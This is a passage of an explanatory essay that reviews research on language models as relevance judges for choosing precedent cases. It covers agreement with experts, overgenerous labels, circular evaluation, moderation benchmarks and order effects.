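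The skill also transferred to Qwen-2, a much smaller open model with 7 billion parameters. It started at 0.44 for legal facts and 0.29 for material facts, and reached 0.69 and 0.60 after training on 2,000 of GPT-3.5's judgments, including the written analysis behind them. A community could therefore run a judge of this quality on its own hardware, although the small model would probably also reproduce GPT-3.5's mistakes.

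### Newer models and their tendency to accept too much

Nobody seems to have published a comparable kappa for a 2026 model that compares whole cases. The closest evidence is the Brazilian study, in which Fernandes and colleagues also gave the 812 pairs to GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Sabiazinho-4, a model built for Brazilian Portuguese. The task was in some ways simpler than choosing precedents, because the documents were legal norms and the queries were short search phrases with no story to compare.

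The kappa between a model and an individual expert ranged from 0.32 to 0.53, while pairs of experts reached 0.55 to 0.73. Even the best match between a model and an expert was slightly worse than the worst match between two experts. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because they received only the text of each norm, while the experts also had its title and, where there was one, a summary. These kappas count near misses as partial agreement, so they aren't directly comparable with Ma and colleagues' numbers.

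All three models overrated the documents' relevance compared with the experts. The experts called between 57% and 67% of the documents irrelevant, but GPT-5 mini did so for only about 27%. In 360 pairs, the experts unanimously judged the document irrelevant. DeepSeek-V3.2, the strictest model, called 77% of these documents irrelevant when given a simple prompt, while Sabiazinho-4 did so for only 48% when it had to give a reason first. Overall, asking for reasons made little difference to the size of the errors.

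Suppose a relevance judge makes errors at DeepSeek-V3.2's rate on 15 candidates, three of which govern the new prompt. It would wrongly rate nearly three of the other 12 as at least somewhat relevant. If the system accepted every case rated relevant to any degree, about half of the accepted cases would be irrelevant, even if the judge found all three that govern the prompt. A stricter threshold would remove some of the irrelevant cases but could also remove some that govern.

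Not every model errs in this direction. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested older and smaller models on two sets of Wikipedia articles that people had judged for an earlier search competition. Llama 3.1 8B accepted at least 90% of the relevant articles but rejected only about 30% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highly. GPT-4o mini rejected more than 80% of those irrelevant articles but missed 36% to 43% of the relevant ones. A community therefore has to measure the errors of the model it plans to use, with its own prompt and cases.

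### Consistent judges can share the same mistakes

Taking the majority answer from several models can compensate for an unreliable judge if the models' errors are independent. In the Brazilian study they don't appear to have been, because the models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. The kappa between different models and prompts ranged from 0.63 to 0.91.

Raina and colleagues found a similar pattern with much stronger models. They had GPT-5.4 analyze freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, then had law students, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro grade the analyses. The model judges agreed with one another more than the students did on how thoroughly each step of the argument was done, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.41 compared with 0.09. But each model's grades correlated with the students' average grade at only 0.16 to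 0.33.

Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were reliable but not valid, meaning that their repeated judgments agreed with each other but did not measure the right thing.

The study graded legal reasoning, which is a different task from judging relevance, and its evidence is weaker than the contrast between 0.41 and 0.09 suggests. The students gave almost everything a 4 or 5 out of 5 and were within one point of each other about nine times out of ten, so their low agreement score is largely the same statistical effect as the kappa of 0.14. Average grades that hardly vary are also hard for any judge to track. On conciseness, the models agreed with one another no better than the students did, at 0.08 against 0.11.

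Still, the two studies together are a good reason not to treat agreement among models as confirmation. If three models all accept case D, the request to read a partner's messages in secret, they may do so because they all tend to give too much weight to the similar subject.

### Good averages can hide bad picks

Researchers use relevance labels to score search systems and find out which is best. Much of the optimism about automated labels comes from a different kind of test, which checks whether the systems come out in the same order when a model's labels replace the human ones. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that both sets of labels put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

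Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, ran this test at TREC, a long-running search evaluation organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their tool, UMBRELA, is an open-source version of a method Microsoft developed for Bing. It prompts GPT-4o to consider what the person searching probably wanted, how well a passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, then score it from 0 to 3. For 77 sets of search results from 19 teams, tau was 0.89, meaning that human and model labels ranked only about 5% of the pairs of result sets in opposite orders.

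That result is possible even if many labels are wrong. A judge that accepts too many passages may raise every system's score by a similar amount and leave the order unchanged. Errors on one query can also cancel errors on another. When Upadhyay and colleagues calculated tau for each query and averaged the results, it fell from 0.89 to 0.55, so human and model labels ordered more than a fifth of the system pairs differently. Even this test doesn't directly measure agreement on individual passages, because it compares systems and each system's score combines the labels of many passages.

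A relevance judge's errors in a case base don't average out. The parent's prompt is a single query with a handful of candidates, so one wrong pick can change the answer.

The individual labels did differ, and UMBRELA, like the Brazilian models, was more generous than the human assessors. It gave its top score to 384 passages that the assessors graded one level lower, and to 263 that they also gave the top score. For a question about disposing of electronic devices, it rated a text on recycling batteries and light bulbs perfectly relevant, while the assessor rated it irrelevant. But sometimes the model seems to have been right. It identified the Roman general Marius as the subject of a text that gave clues without naming him, which the assessor apparently missed.

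Agreement also depends on the measure used to score search systems. Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 systems using their models' labels and compared the order with the one from the experts' combined labels. The two orders were usually close when the measure gave extra weight to results near the top of the list, with a tau between 0.81 and 0.94. For plain precision and recall over the top ten results, tau was between 0.77 and 0.87. Precision and recall are closer to what matters for precedents, especially when every accepted case gets an equal vote. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest errors on individual documents but wasn't the best at ranking systems, so the best model for one task may not be the best for the other.

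### Whether a model can supply the answer key

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA can replace human assessors for comparing search systems. Much of its appeal is lower cost, since labeling for a typical TREC task occupies about six contractors for two to four weeks. In their study, human assessors labeled 27 queries entirely by hand, while UMBRELA labeled all 301. Letting people filter or correct the model's labels didn't make the ranking of systems noticeably more accurate.

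Faggioli and colleagues had found nearly the same correlation, 0.86, using GPT-3.5 in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), and still advised against abandoning human assessors. Soboroff gives a more fundamental reason in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), which is that no system can score higher than the answer key it is tested against. If a model writes the key, a better model that finds a relevant document the first one missed will lose points for it. Soboroff also coauthored the UMBRELA study, which appeared two months later.

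Soboroff accepts that human labels also impose a ceiling, since assessors make mistakes and a second assessor would score less than perfectly against the first. But search systems are supposed to serve people, so human judgment is still the right standard. The argument is even stronger for a case base, which exists to record what a particular community decided. A test against a model's labels would only measure how closely one model resembles another.

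Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reexamined the TREC data. Some systems were so poor that any labels would have put them last, which raised the overall correlation. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51. One entry came fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the human ones. Its creators had built it to exploit automatic scoring by having GPT-4o grade the passages and ranking them by grade.

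They also simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to rerank its results. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's own labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 on human labels. The two sets of labels tended to rank the top five systems in opposite orders, with a tau of −0.40.

Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the disagreement among the best systems may be noise, since there were only 27 hand-labeled queries and the top systems were close together. The UMBRELA study also had no second group of human assessors, so it couldn't measure how much two people would have differed. In the Brazilian study, models sometimes reproduced the experts' combined ranking better than a single expert did, although two of the four experts had skipped about a tenth of the pairs. A community with only one assessor might reasonably wonder whether a model would be more stable.

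A model can still be useful for choosing cases. In the same simulation, reranking with UMBRELA consistently improved the results according to the human labels. Soboroff holds that judging relevance and searching are the same problem, so a good automatic assessor belongs inside the search system. The evaluation becomes circular only when the model that picks the precedents, or one much like it, also supplies the labels for evaluating those picks.

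Soboroff allows some exceptions. A model can help with the answer key if it has information that the tested systems lack, such as human labels for the same queries. Its labels may also be good enough as rough training data. Ma and colleagues trained an older search model on 20,000 labels from GPT-3.5, which raised its ranking score on LeCaRD from 0.88 to 0.93.

Human labels used for testing should come from people who haven't seen the model's answer. Fernandes and colleagues describe an earlier Brazilian dataset of court decisions for which an expert reviewed a model's scores and agreed with them completely. The dataset's creators suspected confirmation bias, since reviewers tend to accept a label unless it is plainly wrong.

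### Whether a correct label rests on the right passage

A model can also give the right label for the wrong reason. When a past decision governs a new prompt on only one issue, the model might accept it because of a passage about a different issue. Its label would match the experts' label and count as agreement in the kappa score, but the person or model making the final decision could follow the wrong part of the precedent. *Section-Weighted Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Retrieval* (2026) raises a similar concern about legal search, where finding the right document can hide a failure to find the exact text a lawyer needs.

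Saha and colleagues tested this with their Wikipedia articles, in which human assessors had highlighted every passage that answered the query. They gave GPT-4.1 mini articles already known to be relevant, along with six worked examples, and asked it to extract the relevant text. Depending on the examples and the set of articles, the assessors had highlighted between 53% and 62% of the text it extracted. It found between 67% and 84% of the highlighted text.

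The models did worst when only a small part of a long article was relevant, or when the relevant text was scattered over several places. With one set of examples, GPT-4.1 mini's precision was 62% for articles with a single relevant passage and 50% for articles with several. Both situations are common in court decisions. The short requests in a case base like Feng and colleagues' should be easier to judge because they contain less irrelevant text.

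Some of the mismatch may be harmless, because two people would also highlight somewhat different sentences. An extracted passage doesn't prove why the model chose its label, because the model might accept an article for one reason and, when asked for evidence, find a plausible passage that supports the same label.

Legal researchers could run a similar test on real cases. The LeCaRDv2 experts had to grade each case and highlight the text that affected their judgment of relevance. Comparing those highlights with a current model's would show how often the experts and the model rely on the same facts when they agree that a case is relevant.

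## Whether model-selected cases lead to the community's decision

A community without expert labels can test a relevance judge by hiding the verdict of a case it has already decided and checking whether the precedents the judge chooses lead to the same verdict. Repeating this over many cases gives the system's accuracy, the share of hidden verdicts it gets right.

Chen and Zhang tested their own system, Case Law Grounding, in this way and compared it with decisions based on written rules.

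### The Case Law Grounding procedure

The system retrieves the 15 nearest cases, has a model accept or reject each one separately, and counts the verdicts of the accepted cases as votes. The nearest case's verdict breaks ties and applies when the model rejects every case. Chen and Zhang used a general-purpose OpenAI embedding model for the search and GPT-4 Turbo for the selection.

The paper defines a precedent as a past case that supports a similar decision because its circumstances are substantially similar. But the model's prompt uses a much weaker standard, under which a past decision is relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment". Nearly any two comments from the same forum meet that standard. The request to read a partner's messages (case D) would easily qualify as relevant to the parent who wants to read a 15-year-old's messages. The prompt also includes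 the moderator's decision on the past comment, which might influence the selection.

Chen and Zhang note that a case labeled "not relevant" may be off topic, or it may be on topic but differ in some decisive way. Lawyers call the second kind a distinguished case, and Chen and Zhang suggest marking these cases separately. If a new comment has neither precedents nor distinguished cases, the case base offers little guidance, and the system could pass the decision to experts or a jury instead of following the nearest case.

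### Results in five groups

One task was to predict whether moderators had kept or removed a Reddit comment. The comments came from r/Coronavirus, r/Games and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. The other task was to predict how toxic one of two groups of people had rated a social media post, on a scale from 1 to 5. Both groups had seen toxic posts online, but only one consisted of people who had been targets themselves.

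When the model selected the cases, accuracy was 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points higher than with written rules in four of the five groups. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, the gain of 10.6 points wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so its absolute accuracy is mainly of historical interest. A current model would probably do better with either cases or rules, but nobody seems to have checked whether the gap between them has shrunk.

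Chen and Zhang also recruited 95 people from the same communities and groups. Some worked from the rules, while others selected precedents from the same kind of list the model received.

| Group | Accuracy with rules | Accuracy with selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, not targeted | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| Toxicity, targeted | 29.3% | 49.0% |
| r/Coronavirus | 66.7% | 90.0% |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 68.9% | 72.2% |
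| r/Games | 73.3% | 89.3% |

Again, every gain was significant except the one for r/AmItheAsshole. An earlier draft of the paper reports no significant difference in accuracy between the model's selections and people's.

The 90% for r/Coronavirus is less solid than it looks because it comes from a single batch of ten comments. The toxicity comparison is also rather unfair to the rules. Chen and Zhang chose posts on which the groups' ratings differed most, but the written guidelines were one general list of signs of toxicity. Nobody can work out from such a list that one group rates a post 2 and another rates it 4, but they can from each group's past ratings. The result shows that cases can convey a group's standards, but a guideline written for that group might have conveyed some of them too.

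The Reddit results are a better comparison because each community had its own rules. Participants also agreed with one another much more when they used cases. For r/Games, Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two assessors, was 0.74 with cases and 0.14 with rules. Part of this increase may come from everyone choosing from the same list. If most cases on the list have the same verdict, two people can select different precedents and still reach the same decision. The toxicity groups, whose members did not share a community, showed no consistent increase in agreement.

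### How much the selection step adds

These gains come from the whole system, and the relevance judge is only one part of it. To isolate the judge's contribution, Chen and Zhang compared the results with two reference lines. The first skips selection and has all 15 candidate cases vote. The second shows the best available outcome by picking the correct verdict whenever at least one candidate has it.

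Selecting cases added little compared with using every candidate. In the earlier draft, which contains the same human results, Chen and Zhang found no significant difference in accuracy between people's selections and a vote of all the candidates. They say the model contributed little, if anything. Most of the improvement over written rules therefore seems to come from finding and following similar decided cases.

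Arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose nine of the 15 candidates have the verdict "remove" and six have the verdict "keep". If the judge accepts a share $a_r$ of the "remove" cases and a share $a_k$ of the "keep" cases, the decision changes from "remove" to "keep" only if

$$6a_k > 9a_r$$

The judge has to accept "keep" cases at more than 1.5 times the rate of "remove" cases. A judge that accepts any case with "some similarities" will rarely be that selective. Even a careful judge has nothing to correct when nearly all the candidate cases have the same outcome.

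Selection seemed to help most when the search went wrong. The full vote became less accurate with three candidates for r/Coronavirus and with ten for r/Games, while accuracy was more stable with people's selections, probably because people discarded distracting cases. Such failures were rare in these tests, so Chen and Zhang suggest that improving the set of precedents may help more than improving selection.

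That conclusion may not hold for other case bases. Each group had only about 100 stored cases, and people judged 10 to 30 comments per Reddit community, so only a large benefit from selection would have been statistically significant. The communities' decisions also covered a fairly narrow range of questions. A general AI assistant receives requests about medicine, surveillance and software that often resemble each other in misleading ways, so its search for relevant cases may fail more often.

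The best-available line is too generous to be much use as a target, because no real judge could reach it without knowing the answer. If each of 15 candidates had only a 20% chance of carrying the right verdict, independently of the others, at least one would have it about 96% of the time. The line would then be at 96% or higher even though most candidates carried the wrong verdict. When the only verdicts are "keep" and "remove", the line mostly measures whether the candidates include both.

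*Case as Judge* (2026) presents a moderation system that has no relevance judge. Each of the 16 nearest cases can vote only if its similarity to the new item passes a threshold stored with that case. If none passes, the system refers the item to a human reviewer. In the evaluation, which used 40,000 stored cases, the leading labels never tied. A large case base makes it more likely that the nearest cases are close to the new item, which leaves less for a judge to do. But a similarity threshold can't detect that two similarly worded requests differ in one decisive fact.

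### How many candidates to retrieve

Chen and Zhang's paper is inconsistent about whether more candidate cases help. In the abstract, they write that larger retrieval windows were beneficial, but in the results section they report no consistent correlation between window size and accuracy. They compared windows of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 cases by taking the selections made from the 15-case window and, for each smaller window, ignoring any case outside it.

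For people who had been targets of toxic posts, accuracy fell as soon as the system considered more than one case, with or without selection. The other toxicity group had the same posts and candidates, and only the ratings differed. Chen and Zhang think the targeted group's ratings may depend more on context, which would make a somewhat similar post a poor guide to how its members will rate a new one. The best window size can therefore depend on whose decisions the case base records.

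The legal results were a reason to keep more than 15 candidates, because many of the cases courts had cited appeared further down the search results. This doesn't really conflict with these findings, because 15 cases were already about 15% of each of Chen and Zhang's small case bases but would be only about 0.04% of a collection of 40,000. A larger window also gives a good judge more chances to find a governing case, whereas without selection it adds votes from less similar cases.

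### Binding and advisory precedents

After selecting precedents, Chen and Zhang's participants also gave their own final decision, and they were free to ignore the precedents. This allows a comparison between treating the cases as binding, with the selected verdicts counted as votes, and treating them as advice to the same people.

Advisory precedents were less reliable than binding ones. In four groups, precedents were significantly more accurate than the rules, but only when they were binding. According to the earlier draft, advisory precedents could match binding ones for r/AmItheAsshole and r/Games with a suitable number of candidates, and they generally beat the rules there. For the other groups, they were often about as accurate as the rules or worse. Participants in those groups apparently could recognize the relevant past decisions and still follow their own opinion.

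This is evidence for binding votes if the goal is to reproduce the community's past decisions. But norms change, and the test counts every departure from the recorded verdict as an error, even one the community would now welcome. Chen and Zhang propose letting people mark a precedent as relevant but wrong so that the community can reconsider it. They also suggest having the system flag old precedents for review. Without something like this, a binding system would keep applying decisions the community no longer supports.

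The finding is also about people, and a language model that reads precedents before deciding may respond differently. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that, in close calls, the verdicts recorded in past cases moved a model toward the same verdict, while the facts of those cases moved it the other way. The verdicts' effect was tens of percentage points when the precedents were close variants of the request, but much smaller when they were variants of a different request under the same policy.

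### Precedents in newer moderation systems

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) tested advisory precedents with two newer systems, Jev and Laya. Both read rules and cases in ordinary language but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. The test had no selection step, and each system received the five nearest past cases.

Two of its five benchmarks test whether a system can identify which rule a text breaks. PluRule pairs a Reddit comment that broke a community rule with one from the same discussion that didn't. HateModerate contains sentences labeled under 41 of Facebook's hate speech policies. An answer counted as correct only if the system named the right rule or correctly found no violation. The system had the full list of rules both with and without precedents, so the difference in results shows what the precedents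 added.

| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| PluRule, official test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| HateModerate | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Jev gained 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points. Laya lost slightly in the first test, gained slightly in the second, and gained more on HateModerate, where it started very low. With rules alone, it had flagged every violation in that dataset but rarely identified the policy violated. The other three benchmarks only require judging whether a post is harmful or offensive. Precedents made Jev better at ranking such posts above harmless ones in all three, but made Laya worse at it in two. The same precedents can therefore be useful to one system and almost useless to another, and a good relevance judge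 can't make up for a final decision-maker that is unable to use the cases.

Half the comments in PluRule broke no rule, so always answering "no violation" would score 50%. In the official results, Jev scored below that baseline with rules alone and only a little above it with precedents.

Mazzoni and Failla also show that such a test can easily exaggerate the value of precedents. When they limited Jev's options to "no violation" and the rules that appeared in the retrieved cases, its accuracy on the official test rose from 53.6% to 58.2%, but the share of violations for which it named the right rule fell from 43.9% to 28.7%. With fewer rules to choose from, it answered "no violation" more often, which is right half the time in this dataset. The retrieved cases can also lack the rule that was broken. They included it about half the time when it was a civility rule, but only 12% of the time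 when it was a rule against reposts.

In a more encouraging comparison, on HateModerate, Mazzoni and Failla removed the written policies and replaced the policy names in the precedents with arbitrary codes. Jev still chose the right outcome 52.5% of the time, slightly more often than with meaningful names. It could evidently match a sentence to similar past cases without relying on what it already associated with a policy's name, such as one that mentions slurs. This is important for a community that uses a word in an unusual way.

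However, cases don't always beat rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared a full written policy with examples of past decisions by Bluesky's moderation service. On randomly drawn posts, all three models' F1 scores with prototypical examples were within 0.05 of their scores with the policy. Gemma 4's recall rose by 0.25 but its precision fell by 0.11, so it missed fewer violations but raised more false alarms. In this study, the examples changed the balance between these two errors more than they improved the decisions overall.

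### Cases on which moderators disagree

All these tests assume that the recorded verdict is the right answer. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities and found that about one in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which moderators, some of them bots, had taken conflicting actions. In one example, an automatic filter removed a harmless joke about body fat because it contained the word "europoor", and a human later restored it.

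The study treated the last action as the community's decision. It tested six language models on 24,000 cases, half of them disputed, and gave the models each community's description and rules but no precedents. The table covers cases handled only by humans and gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "approve" and "remove".

| Model | Undisputed | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 |
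| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The models did about as well on disputed cases as random guessing, which would score around 0.5 if the two outcomes were equally common. They weren't very good at undisputed cases either.

Alipour and colleagues argue that disputed cases are inherently harder and that better models may not be enough to resolve them. The evidence for this is limited because they measured difficulty by how well a small language model could predict the outcome from the comment alone. A moderator may also know the rest of the conversation, the user's history and what the team did last time. Precedents could supply some of that knowledge, but the study didn't test them.

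Its results are more troubling for the answer key. Human moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had on average 51 days more experience than that colleague. The reversals could reflect better judgment, but the final verdict may also just be the more senior person's opinion. If one case in seven were disputed and every disputed case were decided by a coin toss, even an otherwise perfect system would get about 7% of verdicts wrong. The disputed cases would be equally unreliable as precedents.

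Recorded decisions can also have little to do with the text of a case. Nearly 40% of the comments in the Reddit logs were logged because moderators had put a whole conversation under review. A harmless comment removed with the rest of its thread would be a misleading precedent, and a judge might score worse for correctly rejecting it. The record can also leave out most of the decisions a community would want. In the Bluesky study, the moderation service flagged only 12% of the violations among random posts, although all the posts it flagged were violations.

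Systems can refer some difficult cases to people, but a community that wants to use confidence to choose those cases would have to check, for each system, how well confidence predicts correct decisions. In the six largest PluRule communities, Jev's reported confidence was at least 80% for 45% of its decisions. Those decisions were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 65.1% for all its decisions. Laya's confidence was that high for only 2% of its decisions, and about half of those were wrong.

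### Right verdicts from the wrong cases

Even with a perfect answer key, this test can't show that the judge chose the right precedents. Suppose the community would decline the parent's request because teenagers are entitled to private conversations. A judge that selects only case D would reach the same verdict based on a dispute between two adults, and the test would count this as a success. If the next parent asked to read the messages of an 8-year-old who is talking to a stranger, the judge might choose D again, and refusing could be a serious mistake.

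Such lucky successes can be common. If 12 of 15 candidates have the correct verdict, a judge that picks three at random and takes a majority vote will be right about 92% of the time. High accuracy may therefore show only that similar requests usually get the same answer.

A more informative score would count only the prompts for which the vote of all candidates gives the wrong verdict or the nearest cases disagree. The near-identical variants in Feng and colleagues' case base would suit this score well, because a judge usually has to notice the fact that changes the verdict to succeed on two variants with opposite verdicts. The community would still need to compare some of the selected cases with the ones its own members would have chosen.

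## The order in which cases are shown

A set of candidates has no natural order. The software usually lists them with the nearest first, but that order says nothing about which cases should govern. A relevance judge is order-invariant if the same candidates in another order yield the same selection. If $S(q; c_1, \dots, c_n)$ is the set of cases the judge selects for the new prompt $q$ from a list of candidates, this means

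$$S(q; c_{\pi(1)}, \dots, c_{\pi(n)}) = S(q; c_1, \dots, c_n)$$

for every reordering $\pi$ of the list.

Language models often fail this test, and the usual quality scores may not reveal the failure. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, had models score passages in groups of 20 and kept those above a cutoff. Five trained models were almost equally good at ranking. But when the researchers shuffled the passages, changing both their order and which ones shared a prompt, the sets that each model kept overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 means identical sets. Exchanging one relevant passage for another is often harmless in a search engine, but it can matter in a case base, where two equally relevant cases can have opposite verdicts.

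### Working through a long list in windows

Fifteen short cases fit easily into one prompt. For longer lists, many listwise judges use a sliding window, which moves from the end of the list to the front, as *An Early FIRST Reproduction and Improvements to Single-Token Decoding* (2024) describes. *RaCT* (2024) gives 20 candidates per window and a step of 10 as example settings. With 100 candidates, the procedure is as follows:

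1. The judge reads candidates 81 to 100 and reorders them, so the best ten move to places 81 to 90.
2. The window moves up ten places. The judge now reads places 71 to 90, which hold ten new candidates followed by the ten it just promoted.
3. This continues until the window covers places 1 to 20, which takes nine calls in total.

Suppose the search ranked a governing case 95th. To reach the final window, it must finish in the top half of eight windows in a row. If it has an independent 95% chance of doing so in each window, it reaches the final one with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%. If it ever finishes in the bottom half, the window moves on and the judge never sees it again. Only ten candidates can move up at each step, so if the last 20 places contain 11 governing cases, at least one is lost even if the judge makes no mistakes.

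The promoted cases also enter each new window in its second half, behind ten candidates that the search ranked higher, so a judge that neglects the end of a list will disadvantage them every time. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models*, criticize windows more generally for allowing only local comparisons and leaving the result dependent on the initial order.

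One alternative is a tournament, described in *AcuRank* (2025), in which the judge ranks small groups and the best of each group advance. A good case can still go out early if its group is unusually strong. Another alternative is to put the whole list into one prompt, which removes the windows but can make the order matter even more. *Sliding Windows Are Not the End* (2024) reports results for a model trained to rank 100 passages at once. It scored 72.6 out of 100 when the passages were in the search engine's order, 20.3 when they were in random order, and 5.3 when the search engine's order was reversed. The search engine's own ranking scored 50.6, so on shuffled lists the model did much worse than no reranking. Its training didn't include shuffled lists, and it had probably learned to rely on the search engine's order. But *JointRank* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose model,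 also did much worse when it read 1,000 shuffled passages in one prompt.

### Which positions suffer

*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured position bias in several rerankers. For each query, the researchers took the top 20 search results, moved the relevant passage to each position in turn, and had the rerankers sort the list. Two of the rerankers, RankZephyr and First, are based on a 7-billion-parameter open model. The existing rerankers did worse when the relevant passage came late in the list.

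On ten datasets, the researchers also compared lists in the search engine's order with shuffled lists. The size of the effect depended heavily on how they had trained the model.

| Training | Search order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| No shuffled lists | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| Randomly shuffled lists | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Qiao and colleagues' full method | 52.4 | 52.0 |

The bias toward early passages has two suspected causes. Models tend to give extra attention to the beginning of a text and less to distant parts, and search engines usually put relevant passages near the top, so a model trained on their lists learns to favor early passages. The improvement from shuffling the training lists is good evidence for the second cause. A simpler mechanism is that when a model leaves some passages out of its answer, the software commonly appends them in their original order.

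In a case base, the judge is there to correct the search. A judge that favors early candidates partly defeats this purpose, because it will repeat the search's mistakes, such as putting the request to read a partner's messages (case D) at the top.

Later positions sometimes have the advantage, though. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, had small models rank films and books for users. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, films near the start of the list were less likely to reach the top five than films near the end. A community therefore can't assume it knows which positions have the advantage with its own judge, and putting the most promising cases first could make them less likely to be chosen.

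### Telling order effects from chance

A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because it usually picks each word partly at random. Researchers have to remove this randomness or measure it separately before they can attribute a change in the model's answer to the order of the cases.

Turning off a model's randomness makes its rankings repeatable, but they still depend on the order in which the candidates are shown. Bito and colleagues calculated each ranking from the probabilities the model assigned to the candidates' labels, so a given list always produced the same ranking. They then tried 20 orders of the same 25 candidates. Across three models and two datasets, Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged 0.58 to 0.70, which means that any two orders led the model to rank 15% to 21% of the pairs of candidates in opposite ways, on average.

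*Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* measured how much a model's relevance judgments vary when it repeats them. A 7-billion-parameter model judged the same relevant document 30 times, always in a group of ten. The variance of its judgments was 0.062 when all 30 prompts were identical, 0.103 when the order changed, and 0.113 when the other nine documents changed as well. Chance therefore explains roughly 55% of the variation, order 36%, and the choice of other documents 9%. The model recognized the relevant document only about 28% of the time under all three conditions, so average accuracy did not reveal the effect of order.

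Small shifts in a model's scores can change many yes-or-no decisions. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, explain this with a model in which each item has a hidden score and the judge accepts it if the score passes a threshold. If the judge accepts half of all items and the scores in two contexts have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of decisions that change is

$$\frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

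Even with a correlation of 0.99, 4.5% of the decisions change. With 0.9, it is 14.4%.

In one study, models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 items in groups of 25, either rating the harm in comments or grading short answers. Assigning the items to new random groups changed 11% to 22% of the decisions. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions, changed at most 8.4%. Models with 14 to 32 billion parameters were steadier but still changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. Most of the changes came from the order of the other items. Like judging which past cases are relevant, these tasks require a separate verdict on each of several texts in one prompt, though the verdicts aren't about relevance.

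### When a strong case comes first

Order also matters because the documents a judge has just read can affect how it scores the next one. In threshold priming, a document gets a lower score after highly relevant documents than after irrelevant ones. Researchers first observed this effect in people who assess documents for search evaluations.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested language models for the same effect on ten search queries. They took documents that human assessors had rated 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, and placed either four documents rated 3 or four rated 0 before them. The model scored the whole batch in one prompt. The researchers repeated this 20 times per query and also tried longer batches.

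For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4 gave the same kind of documents an average score of 0.88 when they followed highly relevant documents and 1.74 when they followed irrelevant ones. Over all ten queries, its averages were 1.08 and 1.67. GPT-3.5 showed a similar effect. But for a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4 gave slightly higher scores after relevant documents. Llama 2 70B also gave higher scores after relevant documents overall when eight documents came first and eight followed.

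Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed up with 49 queries in *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, where they tried to reduce the effect by telling the model to imitate a personality. Imitating a highly agreeable person reduced priming in all eight test settings for two Llama 3 models, but in none for GPT-3.5. They didn't test whether the judgments became more accurate. All the models in both studies are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the relevance experiment with current ones. However, *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* reports a contrast in the same direction in newer work on approval decisions.

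If priming occurs in a case base, a judge will be more likely to accept a borderline precedent after several useless candidates than after an excellent one. Some contrast may be useful when the judge ranks cases, but its decision about whether a case governs shouldn't depend on whether a better case came just before it.

### Separate calls for each case

Judging candidate cases one at a time seems to prevent order effects, but only if each judgment starts from a blank context. To save money, software sometimes sends the candidates one after another in a single conversation, which leaves the earlier answers in the model's context.

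Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested 12 models this way, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no questions about code, comments and meals. Each question came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The earlier answers shifted the next one toward the same verdict by about five percentage points on average. The shift was about twice as large on items where the model was already uncertain. Five earlier answers had as much effect as 50. The average is somewhat uncertain because the software couldn't interpret 7% of the responses. In the worst case, including them would have made the effect very small.

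This pull is opposite to threshold priming, possibly because earlier texts and earlier verdicts affect a model differently. When Xie and Alanwar replaced only the earlier verdicts in a prompt, 7% to 23% of the decisions on a later item changed, and when they replaced only the earlier texts, 9% to 26% did. Their experiment shows that both matter, but not that they pull in opposite directions.

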